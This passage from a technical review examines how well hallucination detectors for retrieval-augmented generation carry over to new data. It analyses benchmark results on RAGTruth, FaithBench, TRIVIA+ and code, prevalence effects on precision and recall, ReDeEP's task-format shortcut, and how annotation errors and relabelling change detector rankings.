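| RAGTruth answers | 4.1 | 84 / 84 | 87 / 87 | 5 / 17 | 61 / 62 |
| RAGTruth business descriptions | 4.0 | 63 / 67 | 72 / 67 | 5 / 58 | 51 / 64 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 3.0 | 70 / 72 | 85 / 84 | 3 / 22 | 55 / 56 |
| FaithBench summaries | 15.4 | 35 / 31 | 35 / 32 | 16 / 62 | 51 / 36 |
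| Older summaries | 46.6 | 52 / 75 | 40 / 42 | 47 / 89 | 55 / 61 |
| Older translations | 13.6 | 36 / 53 | 42 / 43 | 15 / 65 | 38 / 66 |
| FAVABench answers | 14.2 | 22 / 45 | 34 / 46 | 16 / 62 | 26 / 42 |
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 32.6 | 37 / 88 | 37 / 76 | 46 / 92 | 55 / 94 |
| Biographies | 22.7 | 16 / 31 | 39 / 41 | 24 / 99 | 49 / 64 |

LettuceDetect-large falls from 84% precision and recall on RAGTruth's answers to 35% precision and 31% recall on FaithBench. Part of this fall comes from averaging scores per response, because a detector gets a full score for each clean response it leaves unmarked. A program that marks nothing would therefore score 82% on RAGTruth's answers but probably no more than about 35% on FaithBench. The FaithBench estimate comes from the Llama detector, which left about 91% of RAGTruth's clean summaries unmarked. If it did the same on FaithBench, where its average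 F1 was 32%, at most about 35% of the summaries there are clean.

The rest of the fall seems to be real. In *RAGognizer*, which uses AUROC and so avoids this problem, LettuceDetect-large also did far worse on a dataset other than RAGTruth. The ranking of the detectors changes too. GPT-5-mini is far behind the Llama detector and LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's answers but ahead on FaithBench, with an average F1 of 39% against 32% and 31%. Averaged over the six rows outside RAGTruth, GPT-5-mini has an F1 of 46%, the Llama detector 37%, LettuceDetect 36% and the PsiloQA model 35%. But GPT-5-mini does worse than the Llama detector on FAVABench and worse than LettuceDetect on the older summaries.

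The PsiloQA model ties with LettuceDetect on these six rows while flagging almost everything. On the biographies, its recall is 99%, but its precision is 24%, barely above the 23% of words that are hallucinated. It probably flags almost everything in RAGTruth's summaries too, even though its recall there is only 22%. If it marks something in every clean summary, each of those counts as 0, and finding nearly every error in the other 22.7% gives an average recall of about 22%. Its precision of 3% matches the share of hallucinated words, as it would if the model flagged all the text.

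FAVA, a detector trained on synthetic errors in Wikipedia-based text, has an average F1 of 76% on RAGTruth's summaries but only 24% on FAVABench, which FAVA's developers made. Huang and Lane suggest that RAGTruth's format resembles FAVA's training data. A simpler explanation is that FAVA marks very little text as hallucinated, since a detector that marked nothing would score 77% on those summaries.

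An unfamiliar source format can also cause false alarms. AlignScore has a sentence-level precision of 25% and recall of 43% on the business descriptions. Huang and Lane think it flags correct sentences there because its training data contained no structured records.

### Detectors carry over the error rate of their training data

Huang and Lane compared how much of each response a detector flags with how much hallucination its training data contains. In RAGTruth's training summaries, the share of hallucinated text is usually close to zero. The Llama detector followed that pattern even on FaithBench and the older summaries, where errors are much more common, so it flagged too little. In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of the answers contain an error, and the model trained on them flagged too much wherever errors were rare.

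This follows from the starting probability that a detector learns from its training data. In terms of odds, which are a probability divided by its complement:

odds after reading = odds in the training data × strength of the evidence

Suppose the evidence about a token is 10 times more likely to occur if the token is hallucinated than if it is clean. RAGTruth's token-level hallucination rate of 5.4% gives starting odds of 0.057. The evidence raises the odds to 0.57, or a probability of 36%, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 does not flag the token. If 45% of the training tokens had been hallucinated, the same evidence would give a probability of 89%, and the detector would flag it.

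If only the rate of errors in the text has changed, a user can correct for it by multiplying the predicted odds of an error by the odds at the new rate and dividing by the odds at the old rate. For a detector trained on RAGTruth and applied to text with FaithBench's rate of 15.4%, this multiplies the predicted odds by about 3.2, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.24. The correction requires a detector that outputs scores and an estimate of the new error rate. It does not help if the detector cannot recognise the new kind of error.

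A detector does not necessarily flag the same share of words in a new dataset as was labelled hallucinated in its training data. LettuceDetect learned from the same labels as the Llama detector, but on Mu-SHROOM, where 33% of the words are hallucinated, it has a recall of 88% and a precision of 37%, so it must have flagged most of the text.

A trained detector can also learn a separate rate for each task. A comparison by Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, shows this. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge RAGTruth's responses directly. In a second version, Gemini also turned the source into a small SQL database, wrote queries to check the response's claims, and compared the results with its first verdict. Each cell in the next table gives precision / recall / false-alarm rate. The false-alarm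 rates are derived from precision, recall and the share of hallucinated responses in the test set.

| Response level (%) | Answers | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, direct verdict | 30 / 98 / 49 | 77 / 96 / 53 | 38 / 93 / 45 |
| Gemini, with database | 43 / 93 / 27 | 87 / 90 / 25 | 56 / 84 / 20 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 66 / 75 / 8 | 91 / 87 / 16 | 64 / 56 / 9 |

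The direct judge behaves almost identically on the three tasks, catching nearly every hallucinated response and wrongly flagging about half of the clean ones. Its precision still ranges from 30% to 77% because the share of responses that contain hallucinations differs between tasks. LettuceDetect flags business descriptions more readily, and its recall and false-alarm rate are both highest there. This helps on RAGTruth, where most descriptions contain an error, but it would be a disadvantage with a better generator that wrote mostly correct descriptions.

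Checking against the database roughly halved the judge's false alarms but lowered recall by 5 to 9 points. The conversion also loses information. In a manual check of 150 source documents, the database captured everything in only 85%.

### What reasoning adds to a prompted judge

In SHAM-Bench, reasoning raised the GPT-5-mini judge's average span F1 over the six tasks from 42.5% to 49.8%. The gain was largest on business descriptions, where precision rose from 27% to 51% and recall from 58% to 64%. Reasoning also raised the average F1 of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, from 29.8% to 44.2%.

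Reasoning lowered some scores in Huang and Lane's tests, although they write that it helps every model on every task. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B scored 54% on RAGTruth's answers, against 67% for the non-reasoning version. The non-reasoning version seldom marks anything, which raises its score on this task because most of the responses contain no hallucinations. Qwen3-4B also scored slightly lower with reasoning on biographies and translations.

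Tuning the prompt automatically was less useful. Huang and Lane gave an optimiser five examples from each dataset and task. GPT-5-mini improved by about three points on grounded answers and four on summaries, but lost four on open questions and five on biographies, leaving its overall score unchanged. Five examples are evidently too few to show a judge what annotators count as a hallucination.

### Code and tool output

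Prompted judges lose their advantage on unfamiliar text when that text is a software patch. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built 74,285 examples from code, the output of developer tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. They had a language model propose small replacements in a correct answer, then applied them automatically, so they knew the exact position of each error. In one example, a real function call becomes "torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)", which calls a function that doesn't exist, and the label covers only "set_active_device".

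For code, the source is a developer's request and the state of the project before a bug fix. Kovács and colleagues added the definitions of functions that the correct answer refers to, because otherwise a detector could not tell a real function from an invented one. They reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set, kept 2,015, and tightened the boundaries of 235 spans. The test projects do not appear in the training data.

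| Span level on code (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 11.2 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, general prompt | 10.8 | 66.5 | 18.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, prompt written for code | 13.2 | 58.9 | 21.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt written for code | 13.5 | 50.1 | 21.2 |
| Encoder trained on the new data | 61.9 | 43.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B trained on the new data | 59.6 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

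The judges find many of the errors, but seven out of eight characters they flag are not errors. A patch has to contain code that is not yet in the project, and the judges often treat any new line as unsupported instead of checking whether it follows from the request. Detectors that judge whole answers have the same problem. Half of the answers in this test contain an error, and MiniCheck-7B has a response-level precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so it flagged essentially every answer.

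The judges do much better on ordinary documents than on tool output and code. With the general prompt, gpt-oss-120b has a span F1 of 60% on research papers and about 66% on documentation and Wikipedia pages, compared with 33% on tool output and 18% on code. The trained Qwen detector still beats it on all five types of source.

The size of that lead is uncertain because the errors are artificial and the same procedure produced the training and test examples. A detector could learn to recognise the injected edits without learning to check them against the source. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this risk on HaluEval, whose wrong answers were written deliberately. On question answering, a fine-tuned detector had a response-level F1 of 97%, and still had 96% when the source passages were removed at test time, so it barely needed them. On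 summaries, removing the source lowered F1 from 96% to 73%. The same check would be easy to run on the code benchmark and would be informative there too.

### ReDeEP and the difference between tasks

Training-free detectors can rely on a shortcut too. ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth is 0.73 when Llama 2 7B scores its own responses, but Dubanowska and colleagues found much lower values when they computed it separately for each task. The table gives their response-level results for two models. The share of hallucinated responses is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

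| ReDeEP, response level | Hallucinated (%) | AUROC | Precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2 7B* | | | |
| Business descriptions | 82 | 0.40 | 79 / 75 |
| Answers | 35 | 0.64 | 45 / 46 |
| News summaries | 34 | 0.58 | 48 / 29 |
| All tasks | 50 | 0.73 | 72 / 68 |
| *Llama 2 13B* | | | |
| Business descriptions | 92 | 0.67 | 94 / 95 |
| Answers | 24 | 0.65 | 31 / 75 |
| News summaries | 22 | 0.53 | 25 / 79 |
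| All tasks | 46 | 0.82 | 59 / 86 |

An overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC on every single task because it also compares responses from different tasks. For Llama 2 7B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The test set has 150 responses per task. There are errors in 123 descriptions, 52 answers and 51 summaries, which makes 226 hallucinated responses and 224 clean ones.
2. AUROC compares every hallucinated response with every clean one, giving 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs. Only 13,466 of them, or 27%, come from the same task.
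3. In 24,231 pairs, a hallucinated description meets a clean answer or summary. In only 2,781 pairs is it the other way round, with a clean description and a hallucinated response from another task.
4. A rule that flags every description and nothing else gets the 24,231 pairs right and the 2,781 wrong. It ties on the other 23,612, which count half. Its AUROC is (24,231 + 11,806) / 50,624 = 0.71.

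This rule, which Dubanowska and colleagues call a naïve classifier, does not use the response. It has 82% precision and 54% recall. For the 13B model, its AUROC is 0.81, almost the same as ReDeEP's 0.82.

If ReDeEP's results by task come from the same scores as its overall result, it correctly ranks about 55% of pairs of hallucinated and clean responses from the same task, and about 80% of pairs from different tasks. That would make it much better at telling tasks apart than at telling hallucinated responses from clean ones within a task. On Llama 2 7B's descriptions, it flagged 24 of the 27 clean ones but only 92 of the 123 with errors. Flagging all 150 would have given higher precision and recall.

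The format of the source may explain how the task affects the score. The business records are in JSON, a structured text format, and turning their fields into sentences probably makes the response look less like the source and more dependent on the model's stored knowledge. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama 2 7B's internal activity to recognise prompts with JSON, and it made no mistakes. ReDeEP's tuning could have strengthened the effect, because Sun and colleagues chose layers partly by their correlation with hallucination labels, and a layer that reacts to JSON would correlate well with the labels when all three tasks are pooled.

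On summaries, ReDeEP has 48% precision and 29% recall with the 7B Llama model, and 25% precision and 79% recall with the 13B model. The difference mostly reflects where the threshold fell, since both AUROCs are close to chance. With the 13B model, ReDeEP flagged 104 of the 150 summaries and caught 26 of the 33 that contained errors.

Sun and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The results by task have caused new confusion because Vukovic and colleagues reprint them beside scores for all six generators. ReDeEP's F1 of 94.2% on business descriptions is the highest in that column, but it comes from the 13B model's responses alone. Because 92% of those responses contain errors, flagging every response would give a higher F1, 95.8%.

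### Later training-free methods

*LUMINA* reports that its detector almost always beats ReDeEP across datasets and models. On the responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, LUMINA's AUROC is 0.857, while the naïve rule reaches 0.78 and 0.76. Task type could therefore account for much of LUMINA's score, but probably not all of it.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a simpler signal on single sentences. A language model reads the finished response twice, with and without the source, and the detector computes

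gap = average of (log p with the source − log p without it)

over the tokens of a sentence. A small gap means that the source made the sentence hardly any more likely, and the detector treats this as a sign of an unsupported claim.

Six scoring models, none of which wrote the responses, gave sentence-level AUROCs of 0.717 to 0.745 on a sample of 600 RAGTruth responses. The narrow range suggests that the choice of scoring model matters little, which is useful when the generator is closed. A prompted judge and a trained fact-checker that read the whole source were more accurate on the same sentences, although the judge needed about 47 times as much computation as the smallest scoring model. The scoring models were least accurate on short answers to questions, because a model that has already learned the answer assigns it a high probability even without the source. The main figures combine RAGTruth's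 three tasks, so part of the AUROC could again come from differences between tasks.

### Settings and probes outside their own dataset

ReDeEP has few settings to tune, but they do not transfer well between datasets. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50, the same as guessing, with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Recall alone would not show this failure, because the threshold was so low that recall was 87% in both cases. Precision fell only from 44% to 39%. Settings tuned on Dolly worked nearly as well on RAGTruth as RAGTruth's own, with an AUROC of 0.72 instead of 0.75, perhaps because almost any settings can easily pick up the difference between tasks.

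Supervised probes did no better in Dubanowska and colleagues' tests. They trained several kinds on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama 2 7B, AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. In the most striking case, a logistic regression on Llama 3 8B's internal activity reached 0.88 on RAGTruth's answers but 0.51 on SQuAD, although both tasks involve answering questions from a short text. The labels may explain some of the drop. On SQuAD, a language model compared each response with a reference answer, so a response could count as hallucinated because it was wrong or incomplete, even if the passage supported every word.

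The probes were also close to guessing when tested across RAGTruth's own tasks. A logistic regression trained on one task had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.56 on the others, and only 0.56 to 0.60 on its own task. These probes read the internal activity at a single token, usually the last, and were trained on one generator's responses. Better probes do detect real errors within a task. Parchiev and colleagues report response-level AUROCs of up to 0.88 on answers, 0.85 on business descriptions and 0.83 on summaries for probes trained on RAGTruth. Differences between tasks can't explain these scores, because each was measured within a single task. The scores don't show whether such probes would work on another dataset.

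### Text by other models

RAGTruth has responses from six generators, so researchers can change the generator while keeping everything else fixed. Chen and colleagues did this with ReDeEP, using Llama 2 13B to score first its own 450 test responses and then all 2,700 from the six generators.

| Response-level AUROC | Own responses | All six generators |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, Llama 2 7B | 0.747 | 0.737 |
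| Flagging every business description | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| ReDeEP, Llama 2 13B | 0.798 | 0.727 |
| Flagging every business description | 0.809 | 0.716 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the 13B model's stored-knowledge signal is less informative about text that other models wrote. But the naïve rule, which uses no signal at all, has a score that falls as far as ReDeEP's for the 13B model and stays level for the 7B model. Llama 2 13B makes far more errors in descriptions than on the other tasks, and this difference is smaller across all six generators. The smaller difference between tasks could explain ReDeEP's entire fall.

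ReDeEP's precision also fell, from 69% to 54% for the 13B model, and its recall fell from 78% to 72%. About two thirds of the loss in precision comes from the lower share of hallucinated responses, which is 35% across all generators compared with 46% for Llama 2 13B. At that lower share, ReDeEP would have had a precision of 58% even if its recall and false-alarm rate had not changed.

Trained probes still work fairly well on a new generator if the tasks and labelling rules stay the same. When *Grounding Probes* left one generator's responses out of training and tested on them, AUROC fell by about 0.02, even when none of the test prompts had appeared in training. Precision and recall at a fixed threshold are less stable. The best probe has an F1 of 76% overall but only about 40% on the two generators that hallucinate least, which do so in roughly 10% of their responses. If its overall precision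 and recall were both 76%, the lower prevalence alone would reduce F1 to about 52%. The rest of the drop must have another cause, perhaps that these generators' errors are harder to find or that the probe was trained on data with a high error rate.

The link between hallucination and simple similarity measures may reverse when the generating model changes. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that hallucinated answers by Llama 2 models resembled the source less than faithful ones, while GPT-4's hallucinated answers resembled it more than its faithful ones. The test included only a handful of hallucinated GPT-4 answers, so the reversal could be due to chance.

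### Long sources

TRIVIA+ has much longer sources. It covers only question answering, so a detector cannot benefit from differences between business descriptions and other tasks. ReDeEP's AUROC on TRIVIA+ was 0.59 with Llama 2 7B and 0.60 with the 13B model, a little below its usual level on RAGTruth's answers. Precision and recall were 41% and 79% with the 7B model, and 37% and 96% with the 13B model. Both F1 scores are about 53%, roughly what flagging everything would give.

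Chen and colleagues gave some of the 645 test responses a neutral score of 0.5 because ReDeEP ran out of memory on them. ReDeEP stores the attention between every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of tokens. On a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, the 7B version ran out on 14% of the responses and the 13B version on 22%.

Every other detector they tested also had a lower F1 on sources above 5,000 characters.

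| Response-level F1 on TRIVIA+ (%) | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 72.5 | 70.2 | 50.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude samples | 73.9 | 73.2 | 50.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini samples | 70.0 | 63.2 | 50.6 |
| Prompted judge | 71.2 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
| Judge with three examples | 71.1 | 73.2 | 59.4 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 70.1 | 72.5 | 53.5 |
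| Flagging everything | 57.1 | 53.6 | 43.5 |

The last row falls too, because 28% of responses to long sources contain a hallucination, compared with 40% for the shortest sources. This difference alone could explain the basic judge's result. A detector with 80% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate, close to the judge's overall figures, would have an F1 of 71% on the short sources and 62% on the long ones.

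The fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT lose 19 to 23 points, about twice as much as prevalence would explain. A likely reason for the fine-tuned model's drop is that its training data lacks long examples. Length may not be the only cause, since TRIVIA+ draws its questions from five datasets with different typical lengths, and some of those datasets may be harder.

### How far new data repairs each kind

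When a trained detector fails on new text, the cause is often that it is calibrated for the wrong error rate or was not trained on the kind of error involved. Training on more labelled data can fix both problems. Kovács and colleagues trained their Qwen detector on RAGTruth and PsiloQA as well as the new material. On RAGTruth it has a span-level precision of 60.1%, a recall of 54.8% and an F1 of 57.4%, only 1.5 points below LettuceDetect-large, so learning the new formats did little harm to its performance on the old one. On code it is 43 points ahead of LettuceDetect-large, although the artificial errors probably inflate its score.

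ReDeEP has much less to adjust. Retuning it on Dolly raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.62, which is still poor. If the score mainly reflects the format of the source, no threshold will make it good at detecting errors within one format. Its failure is also harder to notice, because a mixture of tasks with different error rates can keep the overall AUROC above 0.7. A trained detector's failure usually shows in how much text it flags, which a user can compare with a small labelled sample of the new material.

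## Annotation errors and what they do to measured precision and recall

Every precision and recall figure on RAGTruth is measured against human annotations, which are assumed to be correct. Niu and colleagues report that their two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. The third review covered only disputed responses, so it could not catch an error that both annotators had missed.

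The response-level agreement of 91.8% is high even after allowing for chance agreement. If each annotator flagged 43% of responses, the share in the corpus, they would agree on 51% by chance. Kappa, the usual correction, is the share of the remaining 49% on which they also agreed, or (91.8 − 51)/49 = 0.83. For TRIVIA+, which has much longer sources, Chen and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.46. Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, so up to six people labelled each item. Kappa measures consistency, so it does not reveal errors that both annotators overlook.

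### What missing labels do to the scores

Suppose annotators marked 80 errors in a test set and a second review finds 40 more. Detector A, which flags a lot of text, had already flagged 20 of those 40, while Detector B, which flags less, had flagged 5.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Spans flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Correct by the original 80 labels | 50 | 50 |
| Correct by all 120 labels | 70 | 55 |
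| Precision, before and after | 50% → 70% | 83% → 92% |
| Recall, before and after | 63% → 58% | 63% → 46% |
| **F1, before and after** | **56% → 64%** | **71% → 61%** |

Adding labels can only raise precision, because some false alarms turn into hits. Recall falls if the detector had flagged a smaller share of the added errors than of the original ones. F1 rises only if the flagged share of the added errors is more than half the old F1. Detector A had flagged 50% of the added errors, above its threshold of 28%, so its F1 rose. F1 fell for detector B, which had flagged 12.5% against a threshold of 36%.

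A detector trained on RAGTruth is likely to behave like B. If the annotators regularly left some kind of error unmarked, the detector learns to ignore it, and the test labels count that as correct. Dubanowska and colleagues warn that artefacts in RAGTruth may correlate with its hallucination labels. They were thinking of differences between tasks, but an annotator's habits could have the same effect. Prompted judges and training-free detectors have no training examples to learn those habits from, so when they flag an unmarked error, it counts as a false alarm. This happens more often when they flag more text.

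### Relabelling RAGTruth

Two efforts to relabel the corpus suggest that the original annotators missed many hallucinations. Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) covers 408 answers and summaries from the test set. Two annotators reviewed them independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,675 test responses from all three tasks in *RT4CHART*. A language model first compared each response with its original labels and flagged 1,546 responses as possibly mislabelled. Two of the researchers then reviewed those cases and added 3,540 spans, which roughly tripled the total. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 responses. For example, one article describes an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary gives "100 passengers and 5 crew".

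They used both sets of labels to compare their own detector, also called RT4CHART, with several others. RT4CHART is a prompted judge in which GPT-4o mini splits the response into claims, checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the source, and then checks it again against the whole source. Each cell gives precision / recall / F1.

| Detector (%) | RAGTruth++, responses | Yu and colleagues' labels, responses | Yu and colleagues' labels, spans |
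|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 92.1 / 23.3 / 37.1 | 90.7 / 54.5 / 68.1 | 72.7 / 29.4 / 41.9 |
| RT4CHART | 84.5 / 71.8 / 77.6 | 78.1 / 92.0 / 84.5 | 39.9 / 58.6 / 47.5 |
| Vectara's consistency model | 100 / 26.9 / 42.4 | 89.4 / 60.8 / 72.4 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 84.3 / 14.3 / 24.4 | 100 / 16.7 / 28.6 | – |
| MetaQA (checks reworded answers) | 94.1 / 21.6 / 35.2 | 85.3 / 10.2 / 18.2 | – |

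LettuceDetect's scores changed in the same way as detector B's. Its response-level precision is ten points higher and its recall 24 points lower than the large version's on the original labels. At the span level, precision rose from 64.9% to 72.7% and recall fell from 54.0% to 29.4%.

Assuming that both tests used the same version, those span scores also imply that LettuceDetect had flagged 54% of the originally marked text but only about 6% of the text that the review added. If the originally marked text is 100 units, LettuceDetect found 54 of them and flagged 83 units in all. Under the new labels, 72.7% of those 83 units are correct, or about 60. Those 60 are 29.4% of the marked text, which therefore now totals about 206 units. The review added about 106 of these, and LettuceDetect had flagged about 6 of the added units.

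The relabelling almost certainly reversed the ranking of LettuceDetect and RT4CHART. Yu and colleagues give no scores for RT4CHART on the original labels, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 1,860 responses. The original annotators had marked errors in only about 940. Even if RT4CHART caught all of those, its F1 on the old labels would be at most 67%, compared with LettuceDetect's 79.2%. For spans, the same calculation gives RT4CHART an F1 of at most 50%, compared with 58.9% for LettuceDetect.

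Part of the reversal at the response level comes from the higher prevalence of hallucinations. About 59% of the responses now count as hallucinated, so flagging every response would give an F1 of 74%. LettuceDetect and Vectara's model both score lower, despite precision of around 90%.

SelfCheckGPT had a precision of 49.7% and a recall of 71.9% in Niu and colleagues' original test. Its scores changed here mainly because it used a threshold of 0.5, so it flagged a response only if most of the ten samples failed to support it, which was rare. LettuceDetect has higher precision and recall on RAGTruth++, so changing the threshold alone would not show SelfCheckGPT to be the better detector.

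### How far to trust the new labels

The new labels may favour prompted judges, just as the old ones favour trained detectors. The researchers used a language model to select which responses to review, so errors that both the model and the original annotators missed are still unmarked. The researchers checked 70 of the unreviewed responses and found over 98% of them correct, but they had also built the detector that scored best. They report that the model disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 responses, and that the final labels also differed from the originals on 1,546. If both counts are right, the reviewers never fully sided with the original annotators.

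Many of the added spans are also matters of judgement. Yu and colleagues class 39% of them as unsupported generalisations and 18% as inferences stated as fact. In one case, the source describes a country as the easiest place from which to enter its neighbour, and the response calls it a "common route", which a reasonable annotator might accept.

The high agreement between RAGTruth's annotators suggests that they applied a more lenient standard and were not just careless. If 59% of responses contain errors and each annotator had overlooked them at random often enough to mark only 35% of responses, the two would have agreed on about 73% of responses, not 91.8%. They must have passed over largely the same errors. A trained detector can learn a consistent habit like this more easily than random oversights.

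### Marks on text that the source supports

Other reviews have found the opposite problem, where annotators marked text that the source supports. GPT-5-mini found at least part of 74.9% of the labelled spans in SHAM-Bench, and Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 that it missed entirely:

| GPT-5.4's classification | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
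| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Detail attached to the wrong person or source | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

Labelling errors here are questionable labels, such as those on fair paraphrases, duplicate spans or stray fragments. GPT-5-mini at least partly found 75% of all labelled spans, or 89% if all the questionable labels are wrong and are removed.

That is probably too generous. No person checked the classifications, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as GPT-5-mini, the judge whose misses it classified, so the two may be lenient about the same things. GPT-5.4 reviewed only the misses, but some of the annotated spans that GPT-5-mini did find may be just as questionable, in which case it got credit for flagging correct text. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5-mini's false alarms, so it doesn't estimate how many were real errors that the annotators had missed.

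*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined the labels on 1,749 single claims from 14 benchmarks, including RAGTruth. Language models flagged 344 suspicious cases. Human reviewers then made the final decisions, judging 117 of the labels wrong and another 159 claims ambiguous, together about 16% of the sample. Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported".

The sample includes 100 claims from RAGTruth, 50 of them originally labelled as supported. After the review, 50 were labelled as supported, 43 as unsupported and 7 as ambiguous. If RAGTruth's unmarked text were full of clear errors, the number of supported claims should have fallen. But 50 claims is a small sample, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

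These corrections changed the ranking of detectors. On the original data, MiniCheck, a fine-tuned fact-checker with 7 billion parameters, ranked second of nine with a claim-level score (the average of F1 for supported and unsupported claims) of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's prompted o1 model at 72.7. On the cleaned data, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and fell to fifth, while o1 scored 85.4 and ranked second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first both times. Huang and Lane expect annotation quality to have little effect on how detectors rank in SHAM-Bench as a whole, but this result gives reason to doubt that for detectors with similar scores.

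It doesn't prove that o1 is better, though. Seo and colleagues reviewed only claims that at least one of four large language models had labelled differently from the human annotators. Correcting or removing such claims tends to help any model that labels claims similarly to those four. The researchers left the four out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 probably labels many claims the same way.

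### Disagreement about boundaries

Annotators can agree that a sentence contains an error and still mark different words. In the ultrasound answer, someone who marked only "20 and 32 weeks" instead of the full eleven words would identify the same mistake but get a word-level precision of 100%, a recall of 36% and an F1 of 53%.

RAGTruth's span agreement of 78.8% shows that even trained annotators often disagreed about boundaries or smaller errors. This figure can't be treated as an upper limit on detector performance, because Niu and colleagues don't define how much two spans had to overlap to count as consistent.

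In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini marked some spans too broadly, which lowered its precision, but it marked others too narrowly, by 31 words on average. RT4CHART often marks whole sentences, which helps explain why its precision is 78% on responses but only 40% on spans.

This penalty would disappear if a labelled span counted as found whenever a detector marked any part of it, but that would also reward detectors for flagging too much text. The 74.9% figure for GPT-5-mini has this weakness.

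### Random and systematic noise on TRIVIA+

The effect of labelling errors depends on whether they resemble the detector's own errors. Chen and colleagues tested this on TRIVIA+ by replacing the final human labels with four noisier sets. A language model produced one set, and about 25% of its labels were wrong. The other three sets had 15% noise. Two of them used real disagreements among the annotators, taken either from selected people or from random items, and the third used labels flipped at random.

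They first scored the same detectors against each set of test labels:

| Response-level F1 (%), by test labels | SelfCheckGPT, Claude samples | Judge with three examples | Judge with rewritten prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 67.5 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Language model's labels | 76.3 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 70.8 |
| Selected annotators' dissents | 67.8 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
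| Randomly chosen dissents | 64.4 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 61.2 |
| Random flips | 61.1 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

Randomly flipping labels lowered every score and left the four detectors within about a point of each other. Using the language model's labels raised every score, by about 24 points for the two judges but by fewer than five for the fine-tuned model. Those labels appear to be the basic judge's verdicts, since both are right 74.9% of the time and the researchers did not score that judge against them. The two judges in the table are the same model with longer instructions, so an F1 of 93% mostly measures how consistent the model's verdicts are when its instructions change.

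Noise in the training labels lowered F1 less. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 66.3% to between 63.1% and 64.3% when the researchers trained it on noisy labels and tested it on the final human ones. The three-example judge's F1 stayed between 68.5% and 69.2%, because noisy labels could affect only those examples.

A drop of two or three points is not much larger than the variation between training runs. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues describe example-dependent noise as especially harmful, but random flips lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 at least as much as the other kinds. None of the four sets reproduces the suspected problem with RAGTruth, which is that annotators consistently missed one type of error in both the training and the test data.

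### Which gaps could come from the labels

The response-level gap between trained detectors and prompted judges on RAGTruth could reverse under different labels. On the original labels, LettuceDetect-large has an F1 of 79.2%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo, which flagged about 1,970 of the 2,700 responses. If GPT-4-turbo's false alarms included the responses newly marked by Yu and colleagues only as often as chance would predict, its F1 under their labels would still be about 74%, compared with 68% for LettuceDetect. Flagging every response would also score about 74%, so this result would not make GPT-4-turbo a good detector.

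The span-level gap in F1 is wider, at 58.9% to 28.3%, but the labels could account for much of it too. In the units used above, GPT-4-turbo flagged 331 units of text and found 61 of the original 100. To match LettuceDetect's F1 of 41.9% on the new labels, it would have to have flagged about half of the 106 added units. It could have done so, since it found 61% of the original ones. If it flagged the added units no more often than other unmarked text, its F1 would be only about 27%.

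On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt had a response-level F1 of 72.7%, far above LettuceDetect's 37.1%, but a span-level F1 of only 8.1%, against LettuceDetect's 23.5%. More complete labels helped it judge responses but did not make it good at locating errors. GPT-3.5-turbo's original span F1 of 12.8% is also too low for missing labels to explain. To match LettuceDetect, GPT-3.5-turbo would have had to flag 97% of the newly labelled text, but it found only 35% of the text that annotators originally marked.

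Missing labels affect comparisons between trained detectors less, because they learned from the same annotations. A lead of a few points could still mean that one detector imitates the annotators more closely without being any better at finding unsupported text.

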